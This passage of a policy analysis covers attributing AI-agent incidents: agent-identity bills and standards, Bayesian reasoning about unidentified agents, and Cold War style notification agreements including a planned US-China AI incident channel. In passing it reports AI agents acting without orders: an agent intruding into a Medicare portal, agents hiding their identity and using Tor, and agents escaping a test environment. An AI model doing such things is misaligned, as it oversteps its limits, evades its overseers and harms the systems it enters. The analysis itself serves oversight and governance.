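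A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, covers agents on an organisation's own network. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have or who built them. The bill calls for a continuous inventory of agents, under standards that would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal contractors bidding for new work would face pressure to comply. Outsiders could not read the inventory, but an operator that kept one could tell a victim sooner whether an agent was its own.

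The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) is closer to a general duty to identify oneself. It targets bots that use a website without first disclosing their identity and purpose. According to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, a publishers' trade association wrote the bill, which is aimed mainly at AI companies that copy articles. It would be unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service that already breaks hacking laws.

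Technical standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to link agents to their users and log the agents' actions. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a victim most needs to identify. The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on next steps scheduled for November.

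PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government also had no unified system across agencies for identifying its own AI agents.

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, go beyond naming agents and call for records of how authority passes from one agent to another, which could help show whether anyone ordered an act. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, wants AI safety institutes to lead the work on identification standards. Britain's institute has experienced the problem as an operator, in the July incident.

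### What silence reveals

Suppose 1,000 drones fly near an air base in a month and 10 of them are hostile. A drone picked at random has a 1% chance of being hostile. If 95% of the 990 harmless drones identify themselves and none of the hostile ones do, about 50 harmless drones and 10 hostile ones stay silent. A silent drone then has about a 17% chance of being hostile.

A hostile drone is certain to be silent and a harmless one is silent only 5% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of hostility. The investigators also have about 60 flights to examine instead of 1,000.

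The result depends heavily on how many harmless operators comply, and on whether hostile ones can obtain a false identity:

| Harmless drones that identify themselves | Hostile share of silent drones, if all hostile drones are silent | If half the hostile drones use a false identity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 80% | 5% | 2% |
| 95% | 17% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 34% |

A rule that half of pilots ignore is nearly useless for this purpose. The last few percentage points of compliance matter most, so a government may gain more by making compliance easy and automatic than by raising the penalties for attackers. False identities mislead investigators and also put the five hostile drones that use them among the drones investigators are least likely to check.

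Even with 95% compliance, five out of six drones that don't identify themselves are harmless, so a missing identification is a good reason to send someone to look but does little to justify shooting the drone down.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can detect the silent drones. Radar can find some silent drones and ships, but websites have no equivalent for AI agents. An agent that doesn't identify itself can look like a person or an ordinary program, and the visitors that don't identify themselves include nearly all humans.

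The number of agents makes it harder to infer hostility from a missing identification. If a website receives a million visits from agents and 10 are hostile, 95% compliance still leaves about 50,000 unidentified visits, of which 0.02% are hostile. Identification is more useful on networks that few strangers have reason to enter, such as a power company's control systems. The company can refuse every unidentified connection to them, which a public library cannot do on its website.

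### Agents that nobody meant to hide

The objection that attackers won't comply is weaker for accidents. An operator that expects to do no harm has little reason to hide, so its agents may already be identifying themselves when something goes wrong. If OpenAI's agent had signed its requests to the Medicare portal, Services Australia could have found OpenAI's name in its own logs, though it would still have had to notice the intrusion.

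An agent may also drop its identity while trying to complete its task. Agents at the UK AI Security Institute invented people and sent data through Tor without being told to. Operators should therefore not rely on the agent to present its ID. They could send all its traffic through a separate gateway that adds the signature and blocks anything it cannot sign. An agent might still get around the gateway, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment meant to contain them.

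A state could sign a deliberate attack to make it look like an accident, but it would then have to admit that it was the operator.

Identifying harmless and accidental activity would also reduce false alarms, even if no attacker identified itself. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence.

### Theft, private models and privacy

Attackers have a reason to steal trusted identities. If an attacker uses a company's stolen signing key, a genuine signature will point to an innocent company. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that people could face false accusations without the money or expertise to defend themselves, and that an ID should not be the only evidence against anyone. Users could also lend their IDs. Investigators therefore need to find out who had access to the key at the time, much as they would find out who was driving a car.

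Operators that run open-weight models on their own machines have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates. This would keep honest hobbyists from losing access to services that require an ID. But it would also give IDs to attackers unless it checked who was asking, and those checks would make it slower and more intrusive.

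Privacy is a legitimate reason for some operators to stay silent. Remote ID shows strangers where a drone pilot is standing, although an American appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the rule in 2022. An agent's ID could let companies or governments follow it across websites and learn a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. If a large share of silent operators have good reasons for anonymity, silence is weaker evidence of guilt.

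States mostly exempt themselves from identification rules. The marking rules for aircraft do not cover military drones, and the AIS requirement for ships does not apply to warships. An intelligence service would also gain nothing by identifying itself as the source of a cyber intrusion. Identification rules are therefore least effective for the operators that could most easily start a war.

Governments sometimes give up secrecy to avoid accidents. After two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the US Navy told its ships to broadcast their identity and position over AIS in busy waters. A government could likewise require identification from its AI agents that have no secret mission, such as those its laboratories test or its ministries use for research.

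## Agreements to notify, investigate and hold back

A victim that has traced a drone or an AI agent to another country still has to ask that country's government what happened, and a rival may not answer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements to address this problem for nuclear weapons in 1971 and for warships in 1972. Later proposals for cyber operations and AI borrow from both agreements.

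The test for any such agreement is whether it would have shortened the time the operator remained unknown in a recent case, and whether a state acting in bad faith would gain from it.

### Reporting nuclear accidents

The 1971 agreement came out of the SALT arms talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the worry was that a malfunction, a human mistake or a misinterpreted incident could set off a nuclear war. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its early warning systems, if there is a risk of war. It must also announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.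 Urgent messages go over the hotline.

The duty to notify covers unexplained incidents, so a government has to report before it has finished investigating. The agreement also lets either government ask the other for information. A victim needs that right if the operator has not noticed what its system did.

Little is public about how often the two governments have used the agreement. In October 1986 an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles off Bermuda, and Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan about the accident before the submarine sank. But American patrols would probably have found the burning submarine anyway, so Gorbachev had little to gain by hiding it.

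The Soviet Union had been much slower to report the Chernobyl accident that April. Two days after the reactor exploded, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation on a worker's shoes and at first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

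That treaty did not help in 2017, when monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. A duty to notify seems to work on governments that are honest or expect to be found out, and AI agents are harder to trace than radiation.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. OpenAI's email to Services Australia similarly failed to reach the right people.

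A permanently staffed office makes this less likely. Washington and Moscow set up two under the 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, and in 2013 agreed to use them for cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Because the warning went to a known suspect, it provides little evidence of how well the channel would work for an unexplained incident.

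### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made mock attacks. The 1972 agreement set rules for such encounters. According to FAS, the main ones require crews to avoid collisions, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, use international signals and refrain from simulated attacks. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, passes information about incidents through naval attachés, and attends a yearly review.

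Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the negotiations took only two sessions of nine days because naval staffs kept them practical and away from political attention.

The agreement survived a serious political crisis. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings.

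John Lehman, then secretary of the US Navy, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. That decline could have had many causes, so the practices that stopped after a complaint are better evidence that the reviews worked.

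The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two navies held one in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements with other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey.

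All this depended on each navy knowing whose ship it had met. The agreement would not have helped identify the drones over Køge or Volkel. It also applies only outside territorial waters, so it would not have covered the Russian ship near Malmö. A state acting in bad faith could follow the rules with its marked ships and send unmarked drones, but it would gain little because the agreement does not require a victim to give anything up.

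### The UN's voluntary norms

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under one norm, a state hit by a cyber incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage. Under another, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The group also wrote in its report that states should substantiate accusations against one another.

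In 2021 a second group added guidance that suits AI agents well. A government should take reasonable steps once it knows of harmful activity on its networks, but it does not have to monitor everything on them. A country is not responsible for an attack just because the attack came from its territory or because it was asked to help stop it. A victim can therefore ask the host country for help without accusing it, and the host can help without seeming to admit responsibility.

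To make such requests easier, the UN opened a directory of contact points in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN periodically checks that they respond. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The UN working group that created the directory finished its work in July 2025 with a report establishing a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, with a yearly plenary session and two specialised groups. The forum was due to meet first by March 2026. It decides by consensus and has no power to investigate, so it can't settle who carried out an attack.

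The directory is the part most likely to shorten the period of uncertainty. If an American contact had passed OpenAI's message to an Australian one, Australia would probably not have handled it as an ordinary report of a software flaw, and might have avoided most of the 12-day delay before its officials asked OpenAI for details. Thailand could also use the directory to ask China about the server in Hong Kong. But China would not have to answer, and the company that rented out the server might have only a false name for its customer.

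An accused government can also exploit the norms by continuing to demand more evidence, partly to learn how the victim detected the operation. Before making an accusation, a victim should therefore decide what it can safely reveal, because a guilty state may not accept any answer.

### An independent body to investigate

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposes a global consortium of experts from companies and universities to investigate major cyberattacks. The consortium would publish its findings, along with its evidence and methods for other experts to check. Governments would have no seats, so that they could not block or steer its conclusions.

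An international panel may struggle to identify an attack's sponsor because the best evidence is often secret. An intelligence agency that has read an attacker's orders won't give them to the panel, which may then identify a hacking team but not the government behind it. Agencies could still tell the panel where to look, but this would help only if the panel found evidence there that it could publish. A state can also refuse to cooperate with the panel or reject its findings.

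An earlier investigation shows the value and limits of outside experts. On 26 March 2010, the South Korean warship Cheonan broke apart and sank, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from several countries, including Sweden, which was not its ally. The investigators recovered parts of a torpedo and blamed North Korea on 20 May. North Korea denied it, China did not endorse the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker. South Korea spent 55 days investigating and did not retaliate militarily.

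International bodies can take much longer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a team to identify attackers in Syria in 2018. Its first report, on attacks in March 2017, came out in April 2020.

A consortium would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI came forward five days after the company announced the intrusion. A consortium might have helped Taiwan more, because outsiders cannot easily check Dream's analysis. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a non-governmental body would suit it better than a UN agency. But the consortium would have depended on Dream or the Taiwanese government for the files, and it could not have compelled foreign hosting companies to produce the records it needed.

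A sponsor could feed the consortium false evidence, break into its computers, or present "we could not determine who was responsible" as a verdict of innocence. The consortium could limit the damage by publishing separate findings on the system, the operator and the sponsor. Failure to identify the sponsor would then not cast doubt on a sound finding about the operator.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

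In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on military autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It is meant to reduce accidental escalation, as well as doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did.

In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the drone's mother ship was nearby. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and returned it five days later. Rules on marking uncrewed vessels, and on who may pick them up, would have made that explanation harder to defend.

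An agreement could also cover how one state's machines respond to another's. SIPRI warns that if one state attacked networks with AI agents and another used them for defence, both sides' agents might learn that aggression works, which could lead to a series of escalating cyberattacks. It suggests testing agents from different developers together in neutral environments and agreeing on norms for how they interact. Such tests might prevent some accidents, but they would not help a victim identify an unknown agent.

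States could start by warning each other, which is simpler than agreeing a treaty. During the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Belarus warned Polish forces that drones were heading their way. Poland's chief of staff, General Wiesław Kukuła, acknowledged that the information helped, though it surprised him. Deep Cuts recommends keeping even limited military channels open for such warnings, and notes that a crisis may create unexpected chances to use them.

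Belarus lost very little by issuing the warning, which supported its story that jamming had sent the drones off course. Poland could use the flight information without believing that story. A notice is most useful when the recipient can act on it whether or not the sender is honest.

If military units had to report stray systems within hours, victims of real accidents would learn who was responsible much sooner. But a state could also attack deliberately and then report the attack as an accident. To discourage this, an incidents agreement should require the operator's state to pay for the damage and share enough data to support its account, whether or not anyone ordered the attack. At the reviews, the parties could then compare that state's claims over several years, as the American and Soviet navies compared complaints.

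Governments have concentrated on other questions. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have mainly been about human control over the use of force. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not. That summer all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), but the dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

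### A duty to tell foreign victims

Most incidents described so far in which an AI agent acted without orders began with a private company, so an agreement between armed forces would not cover them. A law could instead require an agent's operator to notify the victim directly.

Existing reporting laws have a different purpose. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified on that ground, and Australia would not have been notified through a report to California.

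A rule requiring operators to give notice within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion would have brought OpenAI's message to Australia forward by at least 26 days, from day 84 to day 58 at the latest. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI had not yet documented the intrusion. A law would also have to require operators to monitor their agents to reduce that delay. The 72-hour rule would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI found the stolen credentials and contacted the company on the same day.

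The first message could be short, giving the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, a contact, and a detail that only the intruder would know, such as the name of a file the agent created. That detail would let the victim check the message without trusting the sender. An ordinary inbox may not be enough, so the operator should also send a copy to the victim's national contact point.

A duty to notify the victim is harder to design when the victim is a rival government. A company's own government may want to delay the notice for security reasons, but a government acting in bad faith could use a permitted delay to keep access to the rival's network. A short limit on the delay would help, as would requiring an independent official to approve any extension, though the rival would still have to trust that official.

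Mandatory notices could give a hostile state some information it lacks, especially about security flaws. An operator can reduce this risk by telling each victim only what its agent did on that victim's systems. Because the victim owns those systems, it usually gains more from learning about the flaw than a hostile state gains from the notice.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest AI equivalent of the 1971 agreement is a planned channel between the United States and China. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the two governments held their last official AI dialogue in May 2024, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

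On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a line of communication rather than a treaty. Within a week both governments had announced a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

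The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel was still only planned on 10 November, when Bessent described it as a fast way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents with its own models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. Much of what the 1971 agreement spelled out remains open:

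| | 1971 agreement | US-China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What a government reports | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear incidents, and unidentified objects on warning systems | Serious AI incidents, with no public definition |
| Whose systems it covers | Its own weapons, and objects it cannot identify | Its own models |
| Can one side ask the other about an incident? | Yes | Not specified |
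| Advance notice | Missile launches towards the other side | None announced |

If each government reported only incidents involving models developed on its territory, the reports could miss the operator, since a criminal in a third country can download a Chinese model and a Chinese agency could use an American one. It would be more useful for each government to also report incidents involving operators on its territory.

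It also matters how serious an incident must be to require notification. Neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare intrusion would clearly count as a national security event, but an operator may not know how serious an intrusion looks to the victim. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

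A government may refuse to answer a hotline. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing may be even less willing to discuss an intrusion in Taiwan, which it regards as part of China. Thailand cannot use a channel between two other countries.

The channel could also make silence look incriminating. Suppose that American investigators think there is a 40% chance that China ordered an attack, a 30% chance that a Chinese operator's agent acted without orders, and a 30% chance that someone else was responsible. A week passes with no notice from Beijing. Assume that Beijing would not report an attack it had ordered:

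| | Before | After a week's silence, if China reports 80% of its accidents within a week | If it reports 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China ordered it | 40% | 53% | 41% |
| A Chinese agent acted without orders | 30% | 8% | 28% |
| Someone else did it | 30% | 39% | 31% |

If American officials assume that China would have noticed and reported an accident, silence makes a deliberate attack look much more likely. But a Chinese company might be as slow to notice as OpenAI was, in which case silence would be evidence of almost nothing. The channel would be safer if a victim could ask a question and promptly get a reply listing which operators the other government had checked and which it had not. The victim could then tell "we don't know yet" from a refusal to answer.

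### Keeping a person in the decision

After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

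The rule would not have covered any of the AI incidents of 2026 in which the operator came forward, because none was a military operation. It also gives victims no way to find out who attacked them. A state could break the rule in secret, or an officer could approve an operation without understanding what the agent would do.

The understanding may still discourage false excuses, because a government that has promised to keep humans in charge of major operations cannot blame one on its software without admitting that it broke the promise. The understanding might also slow retaliation, if the person in charge has the time and authority to ask whether the suspect has been correctly identified.
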